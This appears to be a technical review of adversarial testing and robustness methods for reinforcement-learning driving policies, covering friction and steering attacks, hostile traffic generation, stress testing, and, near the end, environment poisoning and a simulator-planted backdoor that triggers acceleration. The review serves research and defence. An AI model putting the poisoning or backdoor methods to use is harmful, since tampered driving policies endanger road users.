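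In the test with the sudden drop in grip, the car is "stable" in the sense that it avoids a spin and keeps drifting in a controlled way. No policy could stay on the target circle while the road is slippery without slowing down considerably. With the usual meaning of the friction coefficient, a car can follow a circle of this radius at no more than about 6.5 m/s when the grip is 0.35, which is below its starting speed. The full target, which includes the car's sideways speed, needs a grip of about 0.92.

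The vehicle model is planar and has only two wheels, so it leaves out body roll and differences in grip between the left and right wheels. All the results come from simulation, and the researchers name tests on real vehicles as future work. They also trained the policy only for drifting, which ordinary cars should never need to do. Training it to handle a loss of grip in a drift may not help it at all with braking behind a lorry on a slippery road. The adversary also changes the grip in response to the car's motion, which doesn't happen on natural roads.

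### Using the policy's own value estimate to choose a disturbance

A tester can also change the dynamics during a drive without training an adversary. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network alongside the policy, called the critic, which estimates the value of the current situation. Three authors of the survey had earlier used the critic to find harmful disturbances. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, calculate how the critic's estimate V would respond to a small change in each number in the observation x. They then take a step of length ε in the direction that lowers V fastest:

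x' = x − ε ∇V(x)/‖∇V(x)‖

Up to this point, the calculation is the same as in an observation attack, but the simulator then changes the traffic itself until x' is a correct observation of it. Suppose the estimated value falls by 3 points for each metre the vehicle ahead moves closer, and by 4 points for each metre the vehicle behind moves closer. With an ε of 1 metre, the method moves them 0.6 and 0.8 metres closer, respectively, and the estimated value falls by about 5 points. The tester needs the critic's weights and a simulator in which every observed number corresponds to something they can change.

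The driving tests used HighwayEnv, a simple simulator of a four-lane motorway in which the car can change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The critic-based attack alters the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, which otherwise follow a basic driving algorithm. With small disturbances, this attack reduced the car's performance more than trained adversaries did, because an adversary learns little when its actions have only slight effects. The trained adversaries did more damage when the disturbances were large, because they could learn to plan several steps ahead, while the critic-based attack makes the best single change at each moment.

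Schott and colleagues then trained policies against each attack in light traffic and tested them at twice the traffic density. The policy trained against the critic-based attack did best, matching or exceeding a policy trained in dense traffic. It also did significantly better in light traffic than an ordinarily trained policy. However, the comparison somewhat favours the critic-based method. Each method had 2 million further training steps, but the main versions with a trained adversary used half of them to train the adversary, while the policy learned nothing.

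Schott and colleagues also used the same calculation to falsify the observations while leaving the real traffic unchanged. Training against these false observations did not help in dense traffic. They attribute this to the policy learning to associate dangerous-looking observations with safe situations. This is direct evidence from driving, though only from a simple simulator, that training against observation attacks may not prepare a policy for changed dynamics.

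### Attacks on the steering command

Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*, attacked the car's actions instead. Their car drives at 16 m/s on a motorway in CARLA and has to overtake six vehicles travelling at 6 m/s. The attack is targeted: the adversary is rewarded for a side collision with one of these vehicles and penalised for any other crash. The reward also discourages the adversary from interfering unless the car is alongside or nearly alongside another vehicle.

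The adversary treats the driving policy as a black box. Wu and colleagues trained the adversary by trial and error in the simulator, with either a camera or an inertial measurement unit, a small sensor that registers acceleration and rotation. The inertial unit is easier to hide but, unlike the camera, cannot detect other vehicles, so they trained the version that uses it partly to imitate the version with the camera.

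Ten times a second, the car calculates its steering command as

command_t = 0.1 × (adjustment_t + δ_t) + 0.9 × command_(t−1)

The policy chooses the adjustment, and the adversary adds δ, whose size is at most the budget ε. A command of 1 or −1 is full steering to one side or the other. With an ε of 1, the adversary has as much influence on the steering as the policy does, and can move the command by 0.1 in a single step. Because 90% of each command carries over to the next, the shift grows to 0.41 after half a second and 0.65 after a second if the policy does not react.

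Wu and colleagues first attacked a policy that steers from camera images. The camera-based adversary, with a budget of ε = 1, reduced the policy's average reward over 30 drives by 84%, from 345.76 to 55.28. The adversary's own reward, which is positive only in drives with the intended side collision, was consistently above 100. This indicates that the car reliably hit the first vehicle it tried to overtake. The adversary with the inertial sensor was slightly weaker and less consistent. Both attacks became much stronger between budgets of 0.25 and 0.75, so the policy seems able to correct disturbances only up to a threshold.

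Vulnerability also depended on the type of driving system. CARLA's conventional autopilot handled small disturbances well but was very vulnerable to large ones. The image-based policy withstood strong attacks better but steered less precisely in normal driving. A third system, a neural network that receives eight calculated driving features instead of images, was stable until the budget passed a threshold and then deteriorated quickly.

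Fine-tuning a driving policy against the attack reduced some of these weaknesses, but the policy overfitted and depended on known attack patterns. Wu and colleagues therefore combined the conventional controller with a neural network trained against attacks. A detector compares the car's movement with a simple motion model's prediction and activates the network only if the two disagree. This reduced the deviation from the planned path under attack by up to 78%. The combination makes sense because the conventional controller can handle the small disturbances that a detector is most likely to miss. The network stays off in normal driving, so it should affect performance little there unless the detector raises false alarms.

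### What the defences achieve and what they cost

The simplest defence is domain randomisation, which varies quantities such as grip and mass at random between training episodes. Its drawback is easiest to see on a racetrack. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) trained policies in simulation and used them to drive a real one-eighth-scale car around a 17-metre track. During training, they multiplied the measured grip by a random factor with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of up to 0.1.

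More variation in grip generally made the laps slower but reduced how far and how long the car strayed off the track. Randomising all the vehicle's parameters, including mass and weight distribution, produced slower laps and more straying than randomising grip alone. Czechmanowski and colleagues attribute this to the policy's lack of memory, which prevents it from identifying the current car's parameters, so it has to drive in a way that is safe for every version of the car. Their racing policy's best lap was still 0.286 seconds faster than an expert human driver's. The experiment involved only natural differences between simulation and reality, and no adversary.

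Random variation can also continue during the drive. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) describes training with noise in the tyre forces that carries over from one moment to the next. This prepares the policy for changes mid-manoeuvre, which the original Budapest policy was not prepared for, but the noise is not chosen to target the policy's weak points.

Giving a driving policy information about the road might prevent some of the caution. In *SceneFactory*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a policy the type of road surface and the depth of water on it, and made one in ten of its training roads wet. On wet asphalt with a grip of 0.86, it reached its destination in 77.9% of cases, compared with 78.0% for a policy trained only on dry roads, which Zhu and colleagues call a negative result. On a dry road, its success rate was only slightly lower than the dry-trained policy's,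 at 77.2% against 77.9%.

The policy with road information did get into less severe situations with other vehicles. For each car, Zhu and colleagues recorded the highest deceleration it would have needed to avoid a collision. On the wet road, the average was 27.8 m/s² with the information and 58.7 m/s² without it. But at that road's grip of 0.86, tyres can provide only about 8.4 m/s², so both averages must include situations where braking could not have prevented a crash. The test was also mild, because many real roads have about that much grip when dry.

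A larger change in dynamics had a much clearer effect in the same simulator. A policy trained with a simple bicycle model always reached its destination in that model, but only 47.3% of the time with more realistic vehicle physics. A policy trained with the realistic physics reached its destination 99.5% of the time in the bicycle model, but its collision rate rose from 4.6% to 48.2% because it steered against forces that the bicycle model lacks. Collisions did not end a drive, so a car could hit others and still count as a success. Training with more realistic physics therefore did not make the policy robust to all other dynamics.

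Adversarial training focuses on the conditions that cause the most trouble. The Budapest study gives the most direct evidence from driving that it can work where randomisation over the same range fails. Pinto and colleagues found almost no drawbacks to adversarial training on their robots, while Ma and colleagues had to weaken the adversary to keep the agent from becoming too cautious. Letting the adversary change only the car's actions also limits its influence, but according to *Taming the Adversary*, this suits uncertain actions better than lasting changes in the dynamics.

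Kim and Sreenath designed robust adversarial policy optimisation (RAPO) to combine the strengths of both approaches. It keeps a collection of simulators with different physical parameters and draws more often from those in which the policy currently does badly. If simulator k has the original weight ρ_k and the policy's estimated value there is h_k, its new weight is proportional to ρ_k exp(−βh_k). For example, if three equally weighted simulators have values of 10, 8 and 4 and β is 0.25, training uses them about 14%, 23% and 63% of the time. A limit on the total change in the weights determines β, which prevents training from using only the hardest simulator. Within each simulator, the network described earlier also gives more weight to bad outcomes of individual steps.

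Kim and Sreenath compared five training methods on a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) that has to guide a load hanging from a cable along a set path. They tested the methods in unfamiliar conditions, including a load twice as heavy as the heaviest in training, a cable twice as long as the longest, and stronger random forces. One of the methods, EPOpt, trains mainly on the simulators in which the policy does worst.

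| Training method | Average error, familiar conditions | Average error, unfamiliar conditions | Crashes, unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (PPO) | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| Domain randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

RAPO had by far the lowest error in unfamiliar conditions and almost the same error as ordinary training in familiar ones. RARL was worse than simple randomisation in every column. This is the opposite of the Budapest result, but here the load and cable stayed the same throughout each flight, so an adversary trained to react from moment to moment was less relevant.

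The crash rates are uncertain. Kim and Sreenath say the rates are based on 20 episodes, but 12% and 16% of 20 are not whole numbers, so the actual number of flights is unclear. With only 20 flights, a policy that crashes in one flight out of ten would have a 12% chance of completing them all. The errors also exclude the flights that crashed, which makes methods that crash often look better than they are.

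On Walker2d, RAPO also earned about as much reward as ordinary training under familiar conditions, and it lost less when mass, inertia, friction or motor strength moved outside the training range. Its main drawback is the extra computation, because every training step requires samples from several simulators. Kim and Sreenath did not test RAPO on driving. They also kept these physical parameters constant within each episode, so it remains unknown how well the method would handle a road that turns slippery partway through a bend.

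## Other road users as part of the environment's dynamics

An adversary can also take control of another vehicle instead of tampering with the tested car's tyres, brakes or steering. The behaviour of other drivers is part of the transition function, so changing how they drive is formally a dynamics attack. Most researchers who do this call it adversarial scenario generation or falsification, and the field is much larger than research on attacks through friction.

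### How another driver's policy enters the transition function

Suppose the tested car chooses an action a while the lorry ahead chooses an action b. A joint transition function T(s'|s,a,b) gives the probability of each next state for every pair of actions. If the lorry driver follows a policy ρ(b|s), the tested car faces

T_ρ(s'|s,a) = Σ_b ρ(b|s) T(s'|s,a,b)

Garrido-Merchán (2026) shows in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the tested car faces an ordinary Markov decision process as long as the other drivers' policies are fixed and depend only on the current state. The transition function of that process, T_ρ, is the joint transition function T averaged over the other drivers' actions, weighted by their probabilities under the policy ρ. With several other vehicles, the sum runs over all combinations of their actions. An adversary who replaces ρ with a hostile policy changes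 T_ρ but not T.

For example, suppose the tested car follows the lorry so closely that it has a 30% chance of hitting it if the lorry brakes hard. An ordinary lorry driver brakes hard in one time step out of 1,000, so the chance of such a crash is 0.03% per step. A hostile driver who always brakes hard raises it to 30%, but can't raise it further, because the 30% depends on the tested car's reactions and tyres. Lower grip would raise the 30% itself. The hostile driver can only change how often the lorry takes each action, so the probability of any outcome is a weighted average of its probabilities under those actions.

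Drivers also act on things that other cars cannot observe, such as a decision to cut in at the next gap. Garrido-Merchán shows that the tested car's problem then becomes partially observable, with the other driver's memory as a hidden part of the state. The policy has to infer the driver's intention, just as it has to infer the grip of the next bend. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that T_ρ keeps changing during training if the other drivers are still learning.

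A hostile driver fits the robust Markov decision process better than friction does, because a driver can brake in one state and accelerate in another, while the same stretch of asphalt cannot have a different grip for every speed. The driver's uncertainty set is therefore rectangular. Garrido-Merchán describes such a problem as a zero-sum game. If the adversary learns the car's command before acting, the car has a deterministic optimal policy. If both choose at the same moment, the optimal policy may have to be random, since a hostile driver can block a predictable lane change. Which case applies to a trained adversary depends on whether its network receives the car's action as an input.

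Control researchers have treated traffic as uncertain dynamics. *Approximate Robust Control of Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2019) describes a motorway planner that prepares for a set of models of other drivers' behaviour. In *Robust-Adaptive Control of Linear Systems* (2020), a car approaches an intersection among vehicles that each have five unknown behaviour parameters. The robust planner avoided every collision, but its average performance was lower.

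### Adaptive stress testing: looking for the most likely crash

An adversary whose only objective is a crash can drive into the tested car, which reveals little about the policy. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) presented it as a general method for black-box simulators and demonstrated it on an aircraft collision avoidance system.

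Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 11.2 m/s. The car was not a trained policy. It followed a version of the Intelligent Driver Model that reacts to the nearest pedestrian in the road and ignores anyone still on the pavement. At each step, the adversary chose the acceleration of one or two pedestrians and the error in the car's measurements of them, so it could change both dynamics and observations. Its reward had three parts:

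- 0 for a collision.
- −log(1 + M) for each step before that, where M measures how far the adversary's action lies from the expected one, in units that correspond to standard deviations.
- −10,000, minus 1,000 times the distance between car and pedestrian, if the run ended without a collision.

The large penalty makes almost any crash better than a near miss. The small penalties then favour the crash that requires the least unusual behaviour.

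This reward is only a rough substitute for probability. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians' actions follow a bell curve, for which the logarithm of the probability falls by M²/2. Their reward subtracts 1.4 points for one sudden swerve with an M of 3 and 2.1 points for three mild deviations with an M of 1 each. The swerve therefore scores higher in the search, but the three mild deviations are about 20 times more likely under the bell curve.

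Koren and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of possible futures. In all three test scenarios, the collisions that reinforcement learning found were more probable. In the first scenario, reinforcement learning needed 800,000 simulator steps, while a single run of the tree search took about 4.9 million on average. Koren and colleagues report 491 million for the tree search because they multiplied that average by 100 to allow for repeated runs. In the second scenario, a single run of the tree search found a collision in about 18,500 steps, far fewer than reinforcement learning needed.

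In two of the three scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame. Only the second scenario exposed a fault in the car, which did not react to somebody walking towards the road until they had stepped into it. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) confirm in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method tends to find unavoidable crashes and to repeat the same kinds of failure. They reduced both problems by building knowledge about driving into the reward. Because a likely crash may be unavoidable, testers have to check whether each crash is both likely and avoidable.

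### Recovering a natural crash rate from hostile traffic

Adaptive stress testing finds individual failures but does not estimate how often they happen. Accelerated evaluation does. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the procedure. The tester starts with the natural probability p(x) of each traffic scenario x, chooses a more aggressive distribution q, draws N scenarios from q, and runs them. If I(x) is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the natural crash rate is approximately

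(1/N) Σ_i I(x_i) p(x_i)/q(x_i)

Suppose dangerous cut-ins occur in one encounter out of 10,000 on real roads, and the tester raises this to one in ten. Each simulated cut-in has a weight of 0.001. If 1,000 encounters contain 100 cut-ins and 20 of those end in a crash, the estimated natural crash rate is 20 × 0.001/1,000, or 2 in 100,000. Ordinary simulation would need about a million encounters to produce 20 crashes.

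The weights become unstable if the tester changes many things at once, because the ratios for all the altered decisions multiply. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) addresses this by drawing only the critical variables from the aggressive distribution and leaving the rest natural. The method also needs q to include every kind of crash that can occur naturally. An adversary that has learned to rely on one manoeuvre violates this condition, so the tester cannot convert its crash rate into a natural one.

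### Hostile drivers trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers train a hostile car the same way they train adversaries that change friction or steering, by trial and error against a fixed policy. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes such a car at a T-junction, trained with separate rewards for collisions and for departures from the road. The researchers then retrained the attacked policies with the hostile car present.

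The names for this work vary with its purpose. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review, groups adaptive stress testing, accelerated evaluation, adversarial reinforcement learning and fuzzing as adversarial search. Chang (2026), in *Interpretable Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, uses the term falsification, because the adversary looks for a counterexample to a safety requirement. Chang trained a hostile car against vehicles with adaptive cruise control and a standard lane-changing model, and reports successful attacks but no collision rate. *D4+* (2025) is closer to computer security. It presents malicious manoeuvres as something real attackers might try, and searches for harmful patterns of acceleration and braking.

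*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) held the hostile driver to explicit rules. It tested two neural policies on a two-lane road in HighwayEnv with one hostile car. Each policy had trained for 8,000 steps, one with a single ordinary vehicle and the other with four cautious ones. The hostile driver receives the positions and velocities of both cars and can change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing.

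It earns 30 points for a valid collision. A collision is invalid if the hostile car cut in too close, braked when it was already too close in front, or accelerated into the back of the tested car. "Too close" depends on a safe distance. For a car following at speed v_f behind one at speed v_l, both in metres per second, it is

(v_f² − v_l²)/(2 × 5) + 0.2 v_f + 5 metres

The 5 in the first term is the assumed maximum braking in m/s², and 0.2 is a reaction time in seconds. For a car travelling at 25 m/s behind one travelling at 20 m/s, the safe distance is 32.5 metres. If the hostile car cuts in 40 metres ahead and the tested car still hits it, the crash counts against the tested policy.

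After training the hostile car, Humeniuk and colleagues recorded its successful action sequences. They replayed these from different starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds while the tested car continued to react. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, chose the starting conditions. This second stage is not a dynamics attack, because it changes only the starting conditions and keeps the hostile car's actions the same.

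Each method could use up to 4,000 test drives, and the researchers repeated each comparison at least ten times. A genetic algorithm that planned the hostile car's actions in advance found more valid failures than either random actions or an adversary from earlier work that received the same reward for every collision. The adversary with the validity rules found even more, and adding the search over starting conditions raised the number of valid failures by another 60% to 70%. The rules directed the adversary towards useful failures as well as filtering the results afterwards.

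The full method found about 200 distinct failures per policy, which the researchers grouped into about 12 patterns. In some, the tested car did not slow down for a braking vehicle. In others, it changed lanes into the hostile car or pulled in too closely in front of it. Humeniuk and colleagues report counts of failures rather than collision rates, and the counts cover drives in which the adversary was still learning, so they do not show how often a fully trained adversary would succeed. The tested policies also had very little training, so a stronger policy might avoid many of these crashes.

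### Attack success when the tested car can react

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) report success rates in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*. They took real traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, ran them in MetaDrive and gave one vehicle a hostile path. For their method, SAGE, they fine-tuned two copies of a neural network that predicts how vehicles move. They trained both copies on pairs of better and worse paths, one mainly towards collisions and the other mainly towards natural driving. Any path that obeyed the map counted as better than any path that didn't. A tester can blend the weights of the two copies to choose how aggressive the hostile vehicle is, without further training.

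The table compares SAGE with a rule-based attack and with CAT, an earlier method that samples possible paths and favours those likely to cause a collision. The last column shows the penalty for crossing road lines in the tests against the trained policy. Lower penalties are better.

| Source of the hostile path | Success against a replayed car | Success against a trained policy | Line-crossing penalty |
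|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based attack | 100% | 65.6% | 6.15 |
| CAT | 94.9% | 30.3% | 6.97 |
| SAGE, most aggressive | 76.2% | 28.4% | 1.37 |
| SAGE, balanced | 50.4% | 13.7% | 0.82 |
| SAGE, least aggressive | 16.3% | 11.2% | 0.96 |

A replayed car repeats its recorded path and never brakes or swerves to avoid a collision, so the first column mainly measures whether the hostile car can hit a moving target. A policy trained by reinforcement learning avoided most of the same kinds of attack. The rule-based attack remained by far the most successful, but its penalty for physically implausible motion was 113.8, compared with 2.5 for SAGE at its most aggressive.

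Even the least aggressive setting succeeded in 11.2% of scenes, so the tested policy may have been weak enough to crash in some of them with little provocation. The comparison does not include the policy's crash rate in the original traffic. The hostile intent accounts for at most the difference between that unknown rate and 28.4%.

Nie and colleagues then trained new policies against each attack. In SAGE's most aggressive scenes, the policy trained with SAGE crashed 31% of the time, compared with 44% for a policy trained only on recorded traffic, and drove slightly faster. The policy trained against the rule-based attack crashed 33% of the time, but it drove about a third more slowly than the SAGE-trained policy and completed 50% of its route on average, compared with 69% for the SAGE-trained policy.

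They also tested each policy on scenes from the other attacks. The CAT-trained policy crashed least often on CAT's scenes (29.8%), and the policy trained on rule-based scenes crashed least often on those (29.3%). The SAGE-trained policy came second on both, at 30.7% and 33.4%. As with the adversaries that varied friction during a drift, a policy's success against the adversary it trained against overstates its robustness. A crash rate of around 30% is still very high, though these scenes are much harder than ordinary traffic.

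Two methods refine this kind of training. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) adapts robust adversarial reinforcement learning to traffic and derives that the best adversary re-weights natural traffic towards harmful behaviour, much like the worst distribution within a Kullback–Leibler budget. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) reports that choosing scenarios to suit the policy's progress reached the same safety threshold in 59% of the training steps that plain adversarial training needed, and gave a 26% lower final crash rate.

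Two policies can have the same collision rate under attack but fail in very different ways, which the rate alone doesn't show. In *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), hostile traffic based on scenes from nuScenes, another set of recorded drives, caused failures in 51.43% of runs for both a lane-following planner and the Intelligent Driver Model. The lane-following planner mostly had side impacts, because the adversary cut in aggressively while the planner kept to its lane. The Intelligent Driver Model failed in more varied ways, including after sudden braking and merging.

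### Whether hostile traffic counts as a dynamics attack

There is a strong formal case for treating hostile driving as an attack on the environment's dynamics, because the hostile driver changes the probability of the next state given the tested car's action, while the car's sensors still measure the new situation correctly. Schott and colleagues classify a change in surrounding vehicles' speed or behaviour as an alteration of the transition function. The attacker needs another vehicle but no access to the tested car's sensors or software.

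The main objection is that the car's own physics stay the same. A policy could learn to avoid every hostile driver on dry asphalt without the car ever sliding. The hostile car is also usually visible, so the policy can respond before contact, whereas black ice may give no warning. However, although the policy can observe the other car's position, it can't observe the driver's intention to brake and may need several observations to infer it.

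In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents against fixed policies for simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, while the adversarial blocker stopped it in 86%, although it never stood up and mostly lay on the ground in contorted positions.

Gleave and colleagues then replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. The runner now won 99% of games against the same adversary. It did worse against a normal blocker, so ignoring the opponent was not generally a better strategy. The adversary had won by moving its body into positions that made the runner's policy output bad actions, not by physically blocking the runner.

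The adversary changed the actual state, and the policy reacted badly to accurate observations of it. Under the definitions used here, this is a dynamics attack, although its harm arises through perception, as in an observation attack. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against this adversary and repeated the attack, the new adversary won by physically interfering with the runner. The same method can therefore exploit either a policy's reactions to what it observes or its vulnerability to physical interference.

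To tell whether a hostile vehicle physically disturbs the car or only provokes a bad reaction from its driving policy, a tester can replay the car's commands from normal traffic with the hostile vehicle present, as with painted patterns. If the hostile vehicle rams the car, the car's path changes even though its commands are the same. If the hostile vehicle only causes the policy to steer off the road, the replayed car follows its normal path. The transition function has changed in both cases because the hostile vehicle's position is part of the state. Neither Humeniuk and colleagues nor Nie and colleagues made this comparison, so the share of their collisions that began with a bad reaction to an unusual but harmless manoeuvre is unknown.

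It makes sense to count hostile traffic as a dynamics attack but report it separately from attacks on friction, brakes or steering. Robustness to one is weak evidence of robustness to the other, because a policy avoids a hostile driver by manoeuvring, and low grip takes away that ability.

### What these methods offer for attacks on friction

The rules that define a fair traffic attack could also limit attacks on the road surface, but they would need adjusting. The safe-distance rule of Humeniuk and colleagues assumes that both cars can brake at 5 m/s², which requires a grip of at least 0.51. On packed snow with a grip of 0.3, they can brake at only about 2.9 m/s², which increases the safe distance in the earlier example from 32.5 to about 48 metres. A cut-in at 40 metres would still pass the original rule, so a resulting crash would wrongly count as the policy's failure.

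Likelihood would help rank the road conditions that a search finds. Suppose grip on a particular winter road follows a bell curve with an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A grip of 0.5 is then about 60 times more likely than a grip of 0.35. The attack by Pan and colleagues treated every friction value within its budget as equally acceptable, so it could not rank more likely failures above less likely ones. Accelerated evaluation could also estimate how often such failures occur, if someone has measured how grip varies on real roads.

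Lee's differential version of adaptive stress testing looks for events that make one system fail but not another. A tester could treat the same car on dry and wet asphalt as the two systems. The search would then return traffic situations in which the car crashes only because of the loss of grip.

Searching traffic and friction together could also reveal failures that searching either one alone would miss. Suppose a hostile car pulls in ahead at a steady 12 m/s while the tested car is travelling at 20 m/s and takes half a second to start braking. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, the tested car needs a gap of 8.1 metres to avoid a collision. With a coefficient of 0.3, it needs 14.9 metres. A 12-metre gap is therefore safe on the first surface and a 16-metre gap is safe on the second, but a 12-metre gap on the second surface leads to a crash.

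Nobody appears to have published an attack that trains a hostile driver and optimises friction at the same time. DriveFuzz can place puddles and other vehicles in one scenario, but it mutates scenarios and doesn't train a driver. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes changing weather, lighting and other road users' behaviour during a drive, but weather settings often affect only what the cameras capture.

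*Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) comes closer, generating both intersection situations and road friction values from 0.1 to 1 in CARLA, but it also lacks a learned adversary. The failure rate did not rise as friction fell, and the researchers concluded that friction had little direct effect on the car's success. This is surprising, because stopping from 10 m/s takes about 6 metres with a friction coefficient of 0.9 and 51 metres with one of 0.1. Perhaps most failures were unrelated to braking, or the tests rarely required the car to brake hard. An adversary that controlled the other vehicles could have forced it to do so more often.

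## Tampering with simulators and learned world models

The attacks described so far change the road, car or driver that a trained policy encounters. An attacker can instead alter the simulator or learned world model that represents them. If its transition function is wrong, a policy may learn the wrong behaviour, pass a test it should have failed, or choose a dangerous path, even though the real road behaves as before.

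### Training an agent towards the attacker's policy

In environment poisoning, the attacker changes the dynamics during training so that the agent learns a policy the attacker has chosen. Suppose a car is following a lorry towards a blind bend. Waiting behind the lorry earns 7 points. Overtaking earns 10 points if the road is clear and 0 if the car crashes into oncoming traffic. On the real road, there is oncoming traffic half of the time, so overtaking earns 5 points on average and a well-trained policy waits. If the attacker lowers the probability of oncoming traffic to 20% in the simulator, overtaking earns 8 points on average. The policy then learns to overtake, even though the reward function and the learning algorithm work correctly, and on the real road it crashes half of the time.

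Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, defined the attacker's goal precisely. The target policy π† has to beat every other policy π in the poisoned environment M̂ by at least a margin ε:

ρ(π†, M̂) ≥ ρ(π, M̂) + ε

Here ρ is the average reward per step. With a margin of 1 point, the attacker in the example can leave at most a 20% probability of oncoming traffic. The attacker looks for the smallest change to the transition probabilities that achieves the goal, because a smaller change is harder to notice. In the example, the probabilities move by an L1 distance of 0.6.

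A task with 10 states and 9 actions has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, so comparing the target policy with every other one would take far too long. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker only has to check the 80 policies that differ from the target in a single state.

They also showed that an attacker who controls the rewards can always succeed, but that poisoning the dynamics is much harder and sometimes impossible. In a task with only one state, for example, every action leads back to that state whatever the attacker does, so the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Their attacker knows the original rewards and dynamics but not the agent's learning algorithm. A follow-up, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), covers attackers who change rewards and dynamics together, and tests the attacks on a navigation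 task.

Some attacks with a similar name do not change the environment. In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024), the attacker falsifies the transitions that the learner observes but leaves the actual transition probabilities unchanged, so inspecting the simulator would not reveal the attack.

### Attackers who adjust the environment as the agent learns

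Two AAMAS papers replaced the one-off calculation with an attacker that uses reinforcement learning. *Transferable Environment Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) nests one decision process inside another. In the inner one, the victim learns a task as usual. In the outer one, the attacker's state is the victim's current policy together with the changes made so far, and its action is a further change to the environment. The victim then trains for a while under the new dynamics, and the attacker responds to the victim's updated policy.

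The attacker's cost compares two processes:

P_i(s',a'|s,a) = T_i(s'|s,a) π_i(a'|s')

P*(s',a'|s,a) = T_0(s'|s,a) π*(a'|s')

The first describes the victim's current policy π_i in the poisoned environment T_i, and the second describes the target policy π* in the natural environment T_0. The cost measures the divergence between them, so it reaches zero only if the victim follows the target policy and the environment is back to normal. This rewards the attacker for small changes, but a victim that kept training in the restored environment could return to its own best policy. The attack therefore works best if training stops soon after it succeeds.

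Xu and colleagues tested the method in two grid worlds, in which an agent moves between cells of different heights. The height difference affects whether a move succeeds, so the attacker could change the dynamics by raising or lowering cells. The attacker wanted the agent to take a particular path to its destination in one world, and to go to a different destination from the one it would have preferred in the other.

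The victim ended up choosing the attacker's action in 95% of the target states in the first world and 94% in the second. An earlier reward-poisoning method reached 85% in the first world, even though it also interfered with the victim's learning algorithm.

Those results assume that the attacker knows how the victim learns. Xu and colleagues then trained the attacker against a substitute agent and used it on victims with other learning algorithms, where it still reached more than 80%. They argue that the environment determines which policy is best, and the algorithm only affects how quickly the agent finds it. This argument is convincing for a small grid, where simple algorithms find the best policy. But a neural driving policy may behave differently depending on the algorithm that trained it, so the attack could transfer less reliably. The attacker could also succeed when it had to infer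 the victim's policy from its movements, though this took longer.

All of these attackers knew the environment's dynamics. *Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022) drops this assumption too. Its attacker can only change environment parameters and watch the victim. A neural network compresses each observed trajectory into a short list of numbers that captures both how the victim acts and how the environment responds. The attacker compares this list with one from a desired trajectory, and is also penalized for moving the parameters away from their natural values.

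In the grid world, the new attacker did about as well as one with full knowledge, but it made large changes to the cell heights. With no explicit penalty for these changes, the heights had moved by 54% on the study's normalised scale by the time the attack fully succeeded. Giving a penalty the same weight as the attack's success reduced the figure to 40% but made the attacker harder to train. A developer who compared the poisoned heights with the originals would easily notice either change.

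The other task was LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a spaceship has to land between two flags. The attacker controlled the wind and wanted the ship to hover near the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 time steps. It changed the wind once every 80 episodes. A victim that used a deep Q-network followed the attacker's desired trajectory almost exactly within two changes, and one that used PPO took three. Both then hovered in the natural environment too, without the attacker's changes to the wind.

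This is more relevant to driving than the grid worlds, because wind is a physical influence on a moving vehicle and the victims were neural networks. But neither paper tested a driving task, and the 2021 paper calls its test domain "quite simplistic". Xu (2022), in a doctoral summary also titled *Transferable Environment Poisoning*, notes the further limitation that the victim does not detect the changes to its environment and keeps training normally. The summary leaves defences and the impact on real systems to future work. The attacker also needs repeated access to the training environment, which would suit an insider or a company that hosts the simulator, but not somebody who can only tamper with it once.

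### A backdoor planted through the simulator

A malicious simulator developer needs no further access once customers have installed the program. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Daze, an attack such a developer could use to plant a backdoor. The attacker wants the customer's trained policy to behave normally until a chosen trigger appears in its observations, then carry out a chosen action, such as accelerating.

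Earlier backdoor attacks changed the agent's rewards, or at least read them. A simulator's developer often can't do either, because common robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet receive an action and return the next state, while the customer's own code calculates the reward. The developer also doesn't know what task the customer will choose.

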